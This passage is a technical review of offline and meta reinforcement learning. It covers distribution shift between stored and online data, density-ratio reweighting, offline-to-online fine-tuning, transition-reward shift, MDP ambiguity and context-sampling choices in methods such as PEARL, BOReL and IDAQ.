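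State-action shift also affects PEARL's actor and critic, but during meta-training the agent can test its overestimates by taking the overestimated actions, which an agent that meta-trains on fixed datasets cannot do. At meta-test, neither agent can correct its actor or critic, because a poor reward for an overestimated action changes only $z$.

### Learning from another agent's experience

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much it matters whether an agent collects its own data. They trained pairs of agents on Atari games using Double-DQN, a form of Q-learning that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. The active agent played for 200 million steps and kept its latest million transitions in a replay buffer. The passive agent trained on the same batches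 in the same order, but played only during evaluation. The two agents differed only in their random initial weights and in which one chose the actions in the training data.

The passive agent generally failed to learn from data that were sufficient for the active agent. Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the experiment on 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates tended to agree for the actions that the active agent usually took and were less correlated for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training continued.

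To find out how much of this came from bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's targets, so both networks trained on the same inputs and targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to its partner, but its scores improved only a little. The researchers conclude that the root cause is the combination of a flexible network and data that cover too few actions, and that bootstrapping amplifies the problem.

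In a harsher version of the experiment, the experimenters copied a trained agent, stopped the original from learning, and trained the copy on new data from the original's continued play. The two agents started with the same weights and policy, so there was essentially no state-action shift at first. The copy's scores still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Each update could change the copy's policy while the data still came from the original policy, so training created the shift that then lowered the scores.

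The copy failed even when it was trained only to estimate the original policy's values. In one run, it was trained on the returns that followed each action, without bootstrapping. Its estimates were accurate for common actions but badly wrong for rare ones, and a policy that chose the action with the highest estimate did as poorly as before. The one-step example fails in the same way, since its estimates fit the data perfectly but have a large error for actions the data do not contain.

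Several changes to the data helped:

- When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent came closer to its partner's score.
- A larger replay buffer for the passive agent slowed its decline but mostly did not prevent it.
- When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially. With an equal mixture it disappeared.

More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so undertraining doesn't explain its poor performance. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless it is strongly regularized. The conjecture goes well beyond their evidence, which comes mainly from Double-DQN on Atari. They note that earlier researchers had learned good Atari policies from fixed datasets of 200 million transitions, and suggest that this worked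 because the datasets were much larger and more varied.

### Old data and narrow data

A buffer of only recent episodes can be too narrow, even though these results might suggest training only on the latest data. In *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019) varied the age of the training data for three actor-critic algorithms (SAC, DDPG and TD3) on simulated robots. In one set of runs, the agent could train only on transitions at least a certain number of episodes old, and in the other, only on the latest episodes. They averaged each learning curve over ten runs.

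Withholding recent data hurt all three algorithms, and longer delays hurt more. Islam and colleagues attribute this to the growing difference between the buffer and the current policy. But the delay also postpones the correction of overestimated values. With a 30-episode delay, for example, an agent that wrongly prefers some action can't train on the consequences until 30 episodes later. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of the data's age.

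The results for recent data are less consistent. Islam and colleagues describe the most recent samples as often the most useful in a caption in the main text, but conclude in the appendix that performance deteriorates when the buffer contains only these. The environments may explain part of the disagreement. Short windows did the most harm with the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, where an episode ends if the robot falls over, so ten episodes from a robot that keeps falling contain far fewer transitions than ten full-length ones. Islam and colleagues suggest that the data there were too sparse for accurate value estimates, and that a short window does no harm where it covers enough states.

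An agent therefore needs recent data to correct its current mistakes and varied data to keep its other estimates accurate. Recent data also matters when a meta-reinforcement-learning agent chooses context for its encoder, but there it serves to make the training input resemble the meta-test input.

### Reweighting stored transitions

Instead of discarding old transitions, an algorithm can give each one a weight according to how likely the current policy would be to produce it. With the density ratio $w(s,a) = d^{\pi}(s,a)/d^{\mathcal{B}}(s,a)$, any average over the current policy's data becomes a weighted average over the buffer:

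$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}[f(s,a)] = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\mathcal{B}}}[w(s,a)\,f(s,a)].$$

Applying this to the critic's updates makes them behave, on average, as though the data had come from the current policy. Gelada and Bellemare (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift*, explain why that is desirable. For a critic that is linear in fixed features, bootstrapped updates converge under mild conditions when the data comes from the policy being evaluated. They can diverge on another policy's data, and even when they converge, the error has no general upper bound. This can happen even when the critic could represent the true values exactly.

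The ratio is unknown, so the algorithm has to learn it. Gelada and Bellemare split it into a ratio $c(s)$ for states and a ratio of action probabilities, $u = \pi(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s)$, and update the first after each stored transition from $s$ to $s'$:

$$c(s') \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,c(s') + \eta\,\big[\,1 - \hat{\gamma} + \hat{\gamma}\,u\,c(s)\,\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $\eta$ is the step size. A state gets a high ratio if the states before it have high ratios and the current policy favours the actions that lead to it. The discount $\hat{\gamma}$, which is separate from the one for rewards, pulls every ratio towards 1. This makes learning more stable, but for $\hat{\gamma}<1$ the result corrects only part of the shift. The method improved performance in tests on five Atari games.

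The main drawback of density ratios is their variance. Suppose a buffer holds 10,000 transitions from one state, 1% with action B and the rest with action A, and the current policy takes B 90% of the time. Each B transition then gets a weight of 90 and each A transition a weight of about 0.1. The 100 B transitions account for 90% of the total weight, so the weighted average is only about as precise as an average over 123 transitions collected by the current policy. Multiplying action ratios along a whole episode increases the variance much more. If the squared ratio averages 1.1 at each step and the steps are independent, the square of the product averages about 13,800 over 100 steps. Learning a ratio for each state avoids this product, but the learned ratios have errors too.

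Reweighting the records cannot supply missing data either. In the one-step example, the line passes through both records exactly, so any positive weights give the same line, and the policy still picks action 1.

Islam and colleagues avoided ratios because they expected ratio-weighted policy gradients to have high variance. They added a penalty on the KL divergence between the states in the buffer and those in recent episodes. In their experiments, with five runs each, the penalty improved DDPG and TD3 across the tested environments and SAC in two out of three.

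### Moving from stored to online data

An agent pretrained on a fixed dataset can correct its value estimates for actions outside that dataset if it then acts in the environment and continues to train, a procedure called offline-to-online fine-tuning. Early in fine-tuning, the agent can lose what it learned in pretraining before it benefits from the new data.

In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) pretrained a simulated cheetah on data from a moderately good policy. When they fine-tuned it on its new experience alone, its average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. They attribute the fall to unfamiliar states and actions in the new data, for which the critic's bootstrapped targets were wrong. Sampling uniformly from the old and new data combined prevented the early collapse but slowed later improvement,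 because the old dataset was so large that each batch contained few new transitions.

Balanced replay samples transitions in proportion to an estimated density ratio between online and offline data. A neural network learns the ratio from examples of both. The agent trains mostly on its new experience and on old transitions that resemble it. The old transitions soon dropped out of training when the dataset came from random behaviour, but many stayed in use throughout when it included expert behaviour.

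Balanced replay alone was not enough, so Lee and colleagues also started from a deliberately pessimistic critic. They pretrained it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$\alpha_0\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s)}\,Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The first term is large when any action has a high estimate, and the second offsets it for actions in the buffer, so training lowers the estimates for unseen actions relative to seen ones. In the one-step example, suppose an integral replaces the sum and the rest of the loss is half the mean squared error. Any $\alpha_0$ above 0.0125 then gives the line a negative slope, so the policy picks action 0 and earns 1.0. The penalty would have the same effect if action 1 were worth 1.5, so pessimism also keeps an agent away from good actions that are missing from its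 data.

The choice of critic mattered most when the data were narrow. On data from moderately good and expert policies, an agent that began fine-tuning with an ordinary critic fell to an average return of zero at one point, while one with a CQL critic kept its initial performance. On random data, which cover many actions, the two performed about equally well. The complete method averages the critics of five CQL agents and drops the CQL penalty during fine-tuning, so that the pessimism fades as new data arrive. It beat the alternatives in most of the locomotion tasks, and removing either balanced replay or the ensemble made fine-tuning slower or less stable.

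Later papers differ on whether to keep any of the old data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) presents WSRL, which discards the dataset after pretraining. The pretrained policy then collects some online data before updates begin. WSRL matched or outpaced methods that kept their offline data, including RLPD, which trains an agent from scratch on equal parts of stored and online data. The same mixture closed the gap for the passive Atari agent.

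Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, found tasks where WSRL won by a wide margin and tasks where RLPD did. They propose a simple rule to predict which approach will work. If the pretrained policy earns higher returns than the episodes in the dataset, fine-tuning should stay close to the policy, and if it earns less, fine-tuning should keep using the dataset. They tested the rule in 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining algorithm, with ten runs each, and compared the best method of each kind:

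| Higher return before fine-tuning | Settings | Staying close to the policy won | No clear difference | Keeping the dataset won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dataset | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The rule was right in 45 settings, or 71%, whereas always favoring the pretrained policy would have been right in 27. It failed when the policy and the dataset were about equally strong, although most of the differences there were small. In a representative case from Li, Ni and colleagues, an agent with a weak policy stopped using its dataset. The critic's squared error on the old transitions rose above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and its values diverged. When the policy was stronger than the dataset, the error peaked near 100 and the values did not diverge.

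The critic may be the part of a pretrained agent least worth keeping. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrain only the actor, by imitation of the dataset. They then add a new critic and train it on the stored data for 0.5% of all training steps before the agent starts to act. They tested this method with four algorithms on eight groups of robot-manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, and it generally matched or improved on ordinary pretraining. One of the algorithms, FQL, gained the most on a puzzle task, where its final success rate was about 0.7, compared with less than 0.4 under ordinary pretraining.

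In their account, the old critic's values were too low. Failed attempts dominate such datasets, and bootstrapping spreads their poor returns to other states. This underestimation is the opposite of the error in the one-step example, and it helps explain why the pessimism that protected Lee and colleagues' agents can hurt performance on other tasks. However, the comparison does not isolate the critic's effect. The critic usually shapes the actor during ordinary pretraining, so dropping it changes both networks at the start of fine-tuning.

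Other recent methods make the transition more gradual. *FORCE* (2026), which fine-tunes robot models that act on images and instructions, adds a small batch of the current policy's episodes to the offline data before full online training. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) removes the offline constraint on the actor step by step. It also cites earlier findings that a pretrained agent can end up worse than one trained from scratch. The initial collapse is often avoidable, but the best way to avoid it depends on the dataset, the pretrained policy and the task.

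### Stale rollouts in language-model training

Reinforcement learning for language models also uses data from earlier policies, though for a shorter time. The model generates a batch of answers, a program scores them, and the trainer makes several updates on the batch, so the later updates use answers from an outdated version of the model. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4 and 16 updates per batch on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters. After 1,600 gradient steps, average accuracy was lower with 16 updates for every algorithm. As with a replay buffer, the policy moves away from its training data. But GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this training, has no critic. It compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, so it has no value estimates for untried actions that bootstrapping could spread. Its difficulty is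 closer to that of density ratios, because it weights each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one, and limits the effect of extreme ratios. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tested these limits at a staleness of 1,024, with the same answers reused for many updates. The usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 blocked so many updates that accuracy levelled off early. Limits of 0 and 5 restored fast early learning, which shows that the old answers were still useful, but wide limits also let through the updates that destabilize training.

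## When the data-collecting policy already knew the task

An agent that takes only actions found in its data avoids most extrapolation error, but the stored rewards can still mislead it. Many offline datasets come from policies that were each trained for one task, such as ant agents trained until they could reach a single goal, so the ant in the data nearly always heads for its goal. An agent in a new task doesn't know the goal, so its first attempts often fail, and its encoder has had little or no training on failed attempts.

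*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that has to choose the one path that leads to a diamond. The robots in the training data always choose correctly. The deployed robot tries the middle path, stops in front of a stone, and has to interpret an outcome that never appeared in that data.

### Five tasks and five actions

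They also give a small example of how misleading such data can be. Suppose there are five equally likely tasks, each with one state and the same five actions. In task 1, only action 1 earns a reward of 1, and the other actions earn 0. The other tasks follow the same pattern, with action 2 rewarded in task 2 and so on. An episode lasts one step, and the agent gets five episodes in the same task. The behaviour policy for each task always takes the rewarded action.

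Every stored reward is therefore 1, and the data imply a return of 5 over the five episodes, whatever the agent does. In a new task, the agent's best strategy is to try the actions one at a time until one earns a reward, then repeat it. The right action is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth, which gives returns of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The average is 3, so the estimate from the data is too high by 2, and by more for any worse strategy.

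With $v$ tasks, $v$ actions and $v$ episodes, success on try $k$ leaves $v-k+1$ rewarded episodes. The best average return is

$$\frac{1}{v}\sum_{k=1}^{v}(v-k+1) = \frac{v+1}{2},$$

while the data imply $v$. The gap is at least $(v-1)/2$, and for large $v$ the estimate is almost twice what any agent can achieve. More data of the same kind would not help, because every new record would also have a reward of 1.

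The data also lack the beliefs that an exploring agent needs. Before the first action, all five tasks are possible, and after a rewarded action, the task is certain. But the deployed agent's first action fails 80% of the time, which leaves it with a belief such as "any task except task 2" that never occurs in the data. The example needs at least three tasks because, with only two, ruling out one identifies the other, and the data do contain that belief.

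### Transition-reward shift

The general definition treats the agent's situation as a pair $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and the belief $b$ gives the probability of each task after the history so far. *Transition-reward shift* exists if, for some $s$, $b$ and action $a$ that the deployed agent can reach,

$$P_{\text{data}}(r,s' \mid s,b,a) \neq P_{\text{online}}(r,s' \mid s,b,a).$$

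Let $P_i(r,s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability of a reward and next state in task $i$. Both sides of the inequality are averages of these probabilities over tasks, but with different weights:

$$P_{\text{online}} = \sum_i b_i P_i, \qquad P_{\text{data}} = \sum_i w_i P_i, \qquad w_i \propto p(i)\; p(s,b \mid i,\mu_i)\; \mu_i(a \mid s).$$

The online weights $b_i$ are the agent's beliefs. The data weights depend on how common task $i$ is, how likely its behaviour policy $\mu_i$ is to reach $(s,b)$, and how likely that policy is to take action $a$ there. In the five-task example, the agent starts with a belief of 0.2 in each task, so action 2 earns a reward with probability 0.2. In the data, only the behaviour policy for task 2 takes action 2, so the action earns a reward with probability 1. The formula in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' appendix omits the factor $\mu_i(a \mid s)$. Without it, the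 data probability would also be 0.2, and their example would show no shift.

The shift arises only when the task is hidden from the agent. The behaviour policy chose its actions based on the task, so a stored action carries information about the task, whereas a deployed agent's action carries none because the agent has to guess. Statisticians call this confounding. If the same policy had collected the data in every task, its actions would carry no information about the task and the two distributions would match.

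The definition considers only agents that choose actions present in the data for their current state and belief, so state-action shift cannot be the cause. Transition-reward shift causes context shift, since action 2 with a reward of 0 can occur in online context but never in buffer context. Context shift can also occur without transition-reward shift. For example, the jittery robot arm that Pong and colleagues describe can produce unfamiliar context even if every action has the same consequences as in the data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues add that transition-reward shift also affects methods without a task encoder, such as those that adapt by gradient steps.

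### Data that fit more than one task

Suppose a robot can go to a circle on its left or a circle on its right. In the data for one task it always goes left, in the data for another it always goes right, and it earns a reward both times. These could be two tasks with one rewarded circle each, or a single task in which both circles are rewarded. We can't tell which from the data, because neither policy ever visited the other's circle.

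Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, call this problem *MDP ambiguity*. Data from tasks $M_i$ and $M_j$, collected by policies $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, are ambiguous if one MDP $M$ and two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ could have produced both datasets:

$$P_{M_i,\mu_i}(s,a,r,s') = P_{M,\pi}(s,a,r,s'), \qquad P_{M_j,\mu_j}(s,a,r,s') = P_{M,\pi'}(s,a,r,s').$$

In that case, even unlimited data would not teach an encoder to tell the tasks apart reliably. It could learn that robots go left in one dataset and right in the other, but that difference describes the policies that collected the data.

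Whether data are ambiguous depends on which MDPs count as possible. If exactly one circle could earn a reward, we could rule out the explanation with two rewarded circles. A neural network usually has no such rule built in, so Dorfman and colleagues give a sufficient condition that works for any set of possible MDPs. The data are unambiguous if every two tasks differ in their rewards or transitions for at least one state-action pair that appears in both tasks' datasets. No single MDP could then explain both datasets, because it would need two different rewards or transitions for the same state-action pair.

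Tasks with frequent, informative rewards usually meet this condition. In cheetah-vel, for instance, the reward at every step depends on the difference between the current and target speeds. Tasks that give a reward only at the goal often do not meet it when each behaviour policy goes straight to its own goal. Transitions can also be ambiguous, as when a robot has to insert a peg into a hole whose position varies between tasks and each expert touches only the hole in its own task.

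### Adding failures to the data

One remedy is *policy replaying*. For each training task, the experimenter repeatedly picks one of the behaviour policies at random, runs it in that task, and records the episode. The data for the left-circle task then include episodes in which the robot goes right and gets no reward.

This requires access to the training tasks and to the policies trained on them, so Dorfman and colleagues present it as advice for collecting data, not as a way to fix an existing dataset. It also requires that, for every two tasks, each task's original policy visits at least one state-action pair that distinguishes them. If both robots stopped before reaching either circle, swapping their policies would add nothing.

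*Reward relabelling* does the same for an existing dataset. It replaces the rewards on a path recorded in one task with those that another task would have given, so a path to the right circle becomes an example of failure in the left-circle task. The tasks must differ only in their rewards, because the same actions would have led along a different path in a task with different transitions. Relabelling also requires the reward function of each training task. Without it, an algorithm would have to predict the rewards, as the method by Pong and colleagues does for new rollouts.

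Dorfman and colleagues consider it a mild assumption that the reward function is known, since the person who sets a task usually writes its reward function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider this extra information that an offline method should not need. The assumption is reasonable for simulated robots, but harder to meet when rewards come from people's ratings.

BOReL, the algorithm that uses these remedies, updates its belief about the task after every step with a recurrent network and feeds that belief to the policy, rather than committing to one guess for a whole episode. In four of the seven test environments, experts on different tasks visit different places, and BOReL did poorly there without the remedies. These four were a grid world, a circular room with a hidden exit, and two environments in which a point robot or an ant had to find a goal on a semicircle. In the other three,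 where the tasks differ visibly at most steps, the remedies had little effect.

The point robot's semicircle again has a radius of 1, but here the robot earns a reward only within 0.2 of the goal. Without reward relabelling, the agent's belief placed the goal at the first point it visited on the semicircle, apparently because it had learned to infer the goal from where the robot went, regardless of the reward. With relabelling, it swept along the semicircle until it found the goal and went directly there in the next episode. None of the agents that collected the data had been trained to search this way.

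Posterior sampling would instead send the robot straight to one guessed goal per episode. From the centre, a random guess would reach the reward in about one episode in eight. A full sweep takes at most about 41 steps (10 to reach the end of the semicircle and 31 to follow it), so it fits into a 60-step episode. During the sweep, every stretch without a reward rules out some goals, and BOReL can use this evidence because relabelling gave its encoder examples of such stretches.

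The remedies do not replace varied data. A later version of *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, by Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, reports the ant's average return on the semicircle for three datasets. The return was 171.8 when the recorded episodes began across a large region, 102.8 when none began on the semicircle, and 99.2 when all began at the same point. Training the critic with CQL, the pessimistic method, added only 4 to 14 points to each return.

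### Ambiguity without shift, and shift without ambiguity

The original five-task example has both problems. Its data fit a single task in which every action earns a reward, and a deployed agent earns far less than the data suggest. Small changes to the example produce one problem without the other.

Suppose each behaviour policy takes the right action 90% of the time and each of the four wrong actions 2.5% of the time. The data are no longer ambiguous, because every task's data now include action 2, with a reward of 1 in task 2 and 0 elsewhere. But the transition-reward shift remains. Across all tasks, 90% of the stored records of action 2 have a reward of 1, whereas an agent that doesn't know the task earns that reward 20% of the time when it takes action 2.

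For the opposite case, suppose the behaviour policies in the two-circle tasks follow the same path and stop before either circle. The two datasets are then identical, so they are ambiguous about which task produced them. But there is no transition-reward shift, because an agent that follows the path gets the same rewards as in the data.

Ambiguity thus limits what an encoder can learn from a dataset, while transition-reward shift makes the dataset unrepresentative of what the agent will experience. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the two problems orthogonal, but policy replaying can address both. The same mixture of policies acts in every task, so an action no longer reveals the task. In the five-task example, action 2 would then earn a reward in one of every five stored records, as it does online.

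### Keeping only familiar episodes

IDAQ (in-distribution online adaptation with uncertainty quantification), the method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose, leaves the training data alone and changes what the agent does at meta-test. The agent tries different task hypotheses and updates its belief only on episodes that resemble the training data:

1. In the first half of its exploration episodes, it draws $z$ from the prior each time.
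2. It gives each episode an uncertainty score and sets a threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores (the 10th in the point-robot environments).
3. It computes $q(z \mid c)$ from the episodes at or below the threshold.
4. In each remaining episode, it draws $z$ from this distribution, and adds the episode to the context only if its score meets the threshold.

On most benchmarks the agent has ten exploration episodes, so its first estimate of the task rests on about one of the first five.

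Two theorems motivate the method. The first concerns an agent whose belief covers both the task and the behaviour policy that goes with it. According to this theorem, if the agent discards every episode that is impossible under its belief, stored and online data follow the same distribution, and return estimates from the data become accurate as the dataset grows. According to the second theorem, with enough data and training tasks, at least one hypothesis in the agent's belief will very probably produce an episode like those in the data. It does not establish how many hypotheses the agent must try first.

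The proof can require an impossibly large number of training tasks. It relies on one of them being close to the new task, and bounds how far the two tasks' reward and transition probabilities can differ. For a world with 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible rewards, 40 training tasks give a bound of 1.99 at 95% confidence, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Lowering the bound to 0.5 would take about $3 \times 10^{289}$ tasks. Real benchmarks are easier because their tasks usually differ in only one or two respects, such as the position of a goal, but the proof does not use this, so the case for IDAQ rests on its experiments.

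Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to score an episode:

- *Prediction error* uses four sets of networks, trained on the stored data, that predict rewards and next states for a given $z$. The score is their average error over the episode.
- *Prediction variance* uses the same networks but measures how much their predictions disagree.
- The *return-based* score is the negative of the episode's return, so the agent keeps the episodes with the highest returns.

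In the five-task example, all the networks would learn to predict a reward of 1 for every action. After a failure, their error is 1, so prediction error detects the unfamiliar episode. Prediction variance does not detect it, because the networks all make the same wrong prediction.

The return-based score counts a high return as a sign of a familiar situation, without comparing the episode with the data. It relies on the assumption that an offline-trained policy does badly in unfamiliar situations. This approach makes sense when the data come from competent policies, but in data from random behaviour, episodes with low returns would be familiar too.

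The table shows results for eight environments. All except point-robot use a simulated robot arm, and their scores are scaled so that 1 is roughly expert level. FOCAL is the offline method that IDAQ uses for meta-training, and in this comparison it uses all online episodes as context.

| Environment | Prediction error | Prediction variance | Return | FOCAL, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
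| Pick-Place | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Soccer | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Drawer-Close | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Reach | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Sweep, medium-quality data | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Peg-Insert-Side, medium-quality data | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Point-robot (return) | −5.70 | −21.29 | −5.10 | −15.38 |

The return-based score did best in six environments and nearly matched the best in the other two. Prediction error worked well in the simpler environments but not in harder ones such as Push. Prediction variance did worse than no filter in six of the eight.

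For the main comparison, Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the return-based score on Meta-World ML1, a benchmark with 50 kinds of robot-arm task. Each kind has 50 versions with different goals, and they used 40 for meta-training and 10 for testing. The data came from scripted policies that solve the tasks. IDAQ scored 0.73 on average, FOCAL 0.53, MACAW (an offline relative of MAML) 0.18, and BOReL 0.04. BOReL had to run without the reward functions that relabelling needs, so its score is weak evidence of how well the method works as Dorfman and colleagues designed it.

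FOCAL and MACAW were designed to receive context from an expert on the new task, and with such context they scored 0.67 and 0.68. Because IDAQ and FOCAL share the same meta-training, their scores also show how much of the loss from online context the filter recovers:

| Environment | FOCAL, online context | IDAQ, filtered online context | FOCAL, expert context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 average | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
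| Push | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Coffee-Push | 0.66 | 1.26 | 0.50 |
| Point-robot | −15.38 | −5.10 | −4.68 |
| Cheetah-vel | −287.7 | −171.5 | −156.1 |

IDAQ closed about 96% of the gap on point-robot and 88% on cheetah-vel, but only a third on Push. Its ML1 average is slightly higher than FOCAL's with expert context, though the confidence intervals overlap. In Coffee-Push, expert context led to lower scores than either kind of online context, so an expert's episodes do not always give the policy the most useful $z$. The return-based filter favours whatever $z$ has worked best so far, which may explain how IDAQ can score higher than a method given expert context.

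This also makes the results harder to interpret. The filter could help because it removes unfamiliar context, or because it selects successful attempts. In support of the first explanation, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that online episodes with higher returns were closer to the stored ones. But with expert data, the successful episodes are nearly the same as the familiar ones, so this finding can't separate the two explanations.

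### The value of a failed episode

IDAQ discards failed episodes, even though they contain information. In the five-task example, a reward of 0 for action 2 proves that the task is not task 2, and the best strategy depends on remembering this.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that the agent can't make good use of the information. Its encoder and policy have never trained on a belief like "any task except task 2", so their output for it is unreliable. In the theory, the agent can't update its belief at all. If it expects action 2 only in task 2, and expects it always to succeed there, then a failure of action 2 has zero probability under every hypothesis, and Bayes' rule requires division by zero. They also argue that a few episodes are too little experience to learn a good policy from online data alone, so the agent has to trust the stored data.

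In the five-task example's data, the action alone identifies the task and the reward never varies, so an encoder can fit the training data perfectly while ignoring rewards. If the agent tried action 2 and failed, such an encoder would still infer task 2, and the agent would repeat action 2 in every episode. The agent would earn 5 if its first guess was right and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.

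If the agent discards failures and draws a new hypothesis at random each time, it has found the right action by episode $t$ with probability $1 - 0.8^t$. Its average return is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{5}\big(1 - 0.8^t\big) \approx 2.31.$$

Discarding failures is therefore much better than misreading them, but the agent still gets less than the return of 3 it would get by ruling out failed actions. An agent that remembers its failures always finds the right action within five episodes, while one that forgets them never finds it about 33% of the time. With many tasks and equally many episodes, the agent that forgets gets about 26% less than the best achievable return.

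An agent could avoid some of this loss without retraining its encoder by recording which values of $z$ have failed and drawing new ones elsewhere. This is simple with five separate hypotheses. With a continuous $z$, the agent would also need to know how far from a failed value to search, and whether the attempt failed because the hypothesis was wrong or because the policy carried it out badly.

The case for discarding failures is weaker when the data contain some. If the behaviour policies choose the right action 90% of the time, 10% of the stored episodes are failures, so an encoder can learn to interpret them and no episode has zero probability under the agent's belief. The filter in the first theorem would keep every episode, but action 2 would still succeed in 90% of its stored records and only 20% of the time online, so the distributions would not match as the theorem claims. The proof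 again leaves out the probability that each behaviour policy takes the action in question. The return-based filter would discard failures that the encoder could have used. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can reject familiar episodes with low returns, and leave recognising them to future work.

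## Training on context that resembles online rollouts

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to train the encoder on context like the context the agent will collect in a new task. PEARL does this in a simple way by training its encoder only on the most recently collected batch, while its actor and critic train on the whole buffer. Rakelly and colleagues argue that context from the whole buffer would differ too much from online context, but that the context doesn't have to come from exactly the current policy.

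### Recent, old and shared context

Rakelly and colleagues tested this choice by training PEARL with three ways of sampling context:

- *Recent context*, the default, comes from the latest batch and is separate from the critic's batch.
- *Whole-buffer context* can come from any point in training and is also separate from the critic's batch.
- *Shared context* is the critic's own batch from the whole buffer, which the encoder receives as well.

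Sampling context from the whole replay buffer made performance significantly worse. Using the same batch for the context and the RL update did better than sampling a separate context batch from the whole buffer, which the paper suggests is "perhaps because the correlation makes learning easier".

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 1% of a task's stored transitions are close enough to the goal to reveal where it is. With Liu's batch sizes, a separate context of 100 transitions has a 37% chance of containing none of them, while the critic's batch of 256 has a 92% chance of containing at least one. About a third of the time, the critic therefore has to predict values near the goal from a $z$ that contains no information about the goal's location. The encoder can't reduce the resulting error, which only adds noise to its training. With a shared batch, any near-goal transition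 that the critic trains on is also in the context.

The two whole-buffer samplers use equally old data, so the age of the context can't explain the difference between them. The poor result for separate whole-buffer context therefore doesn't measure context shift alone. Sharing the batch also creates a mismatch, because an agent in a new task has to act in states its context doesn't yet contain.

### The cost of fresh context

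Training on fresh context requires more interaction with the environment. At Liu's default settings, one training iteration has 2,000 gradient steps, each using 16 contexts of 100 transitions, so the encoder processes 3.2 million context transitions. The agent collects only 5,000 transitions in the same iteration. If every context had to come from new episodes, the agent would need 640 times as much experience and would lose the efficiency that makes off-policy training attractive.

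Even the recent data are fairly old at these settings. The agent returns to a given training task about once every 20 iterations, so a task's latest batch is on average about 19 iterations, or nearly 40,000 gradient steps, old. Each of the batch's 400 transitions appears in about 1,600 contexts before the agent replaces it. Collecting data more often would give fresher context but require more environment interaction, while keeping several batches would give more varied but older context. Rakelly and colleagues write that their compromise retains the performance of on-policy context, but they did not compare it with a strictly on-policy sampler.

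CASTER (Wang et al.) argues that recent context only partly fixes the problem, because a gap between buffer and online context remained in PEARL even after its encoder had trained on recent data. CASTER gives the encoder a separate buffer that contains only episodes from its exploration policy, and the agent collects those episodes the same way in meta-training and at meta-test.

*Memory Sequence Length of Data Sampling Impacts the Adaptation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qian and Liu, 2024) later varied the age of the data directly. It trained PEARL and VariBAD, whose encoder also learns to predict how the environment responds, with buffers that either kept the whole history or were emptied at the start of every iteration. On a test task where an ant had to find a goal on a semicircle, PEARL reached the goal in all five episodes after training on recent data but could not find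 it after training on the whole history. VariBAD found the goal within two episodes either way.

This supports using recent data for PEARL, but emptying the buffers changed the data for the actor and critic as well as for the encoder, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of context. The paper is also inconsistent about adaptation. Its list of findings says that recent data made PEARL converge faster on navigation tasks without improving its adaptation, but its results section describes better adaptation. Zhang and colleagues attribute VariBAD's robustness to its being designed to choose the best action given the whole history, whereas posterior sampling depends more on recent context.

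Recent context also helps only if the encoder has learned to use context. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, gave PEARL's encoder a window of recent experience and trained the agent on ten robot-arm tasks. On a task outside this set, the agent did not improve as it collected context. The same happened on new Atari games.

Mandi and colleagues suggest that the robot arm's training tasks looked so different that the policy could recognise each from the camera image, so the encoder never had to learn anything useful from the context. PEARL did adapt when the tasks were variations of a single task, pushing buttons of different colours. On three Atari games, training the network's weights on the new game improved performance, whereas new context had not.

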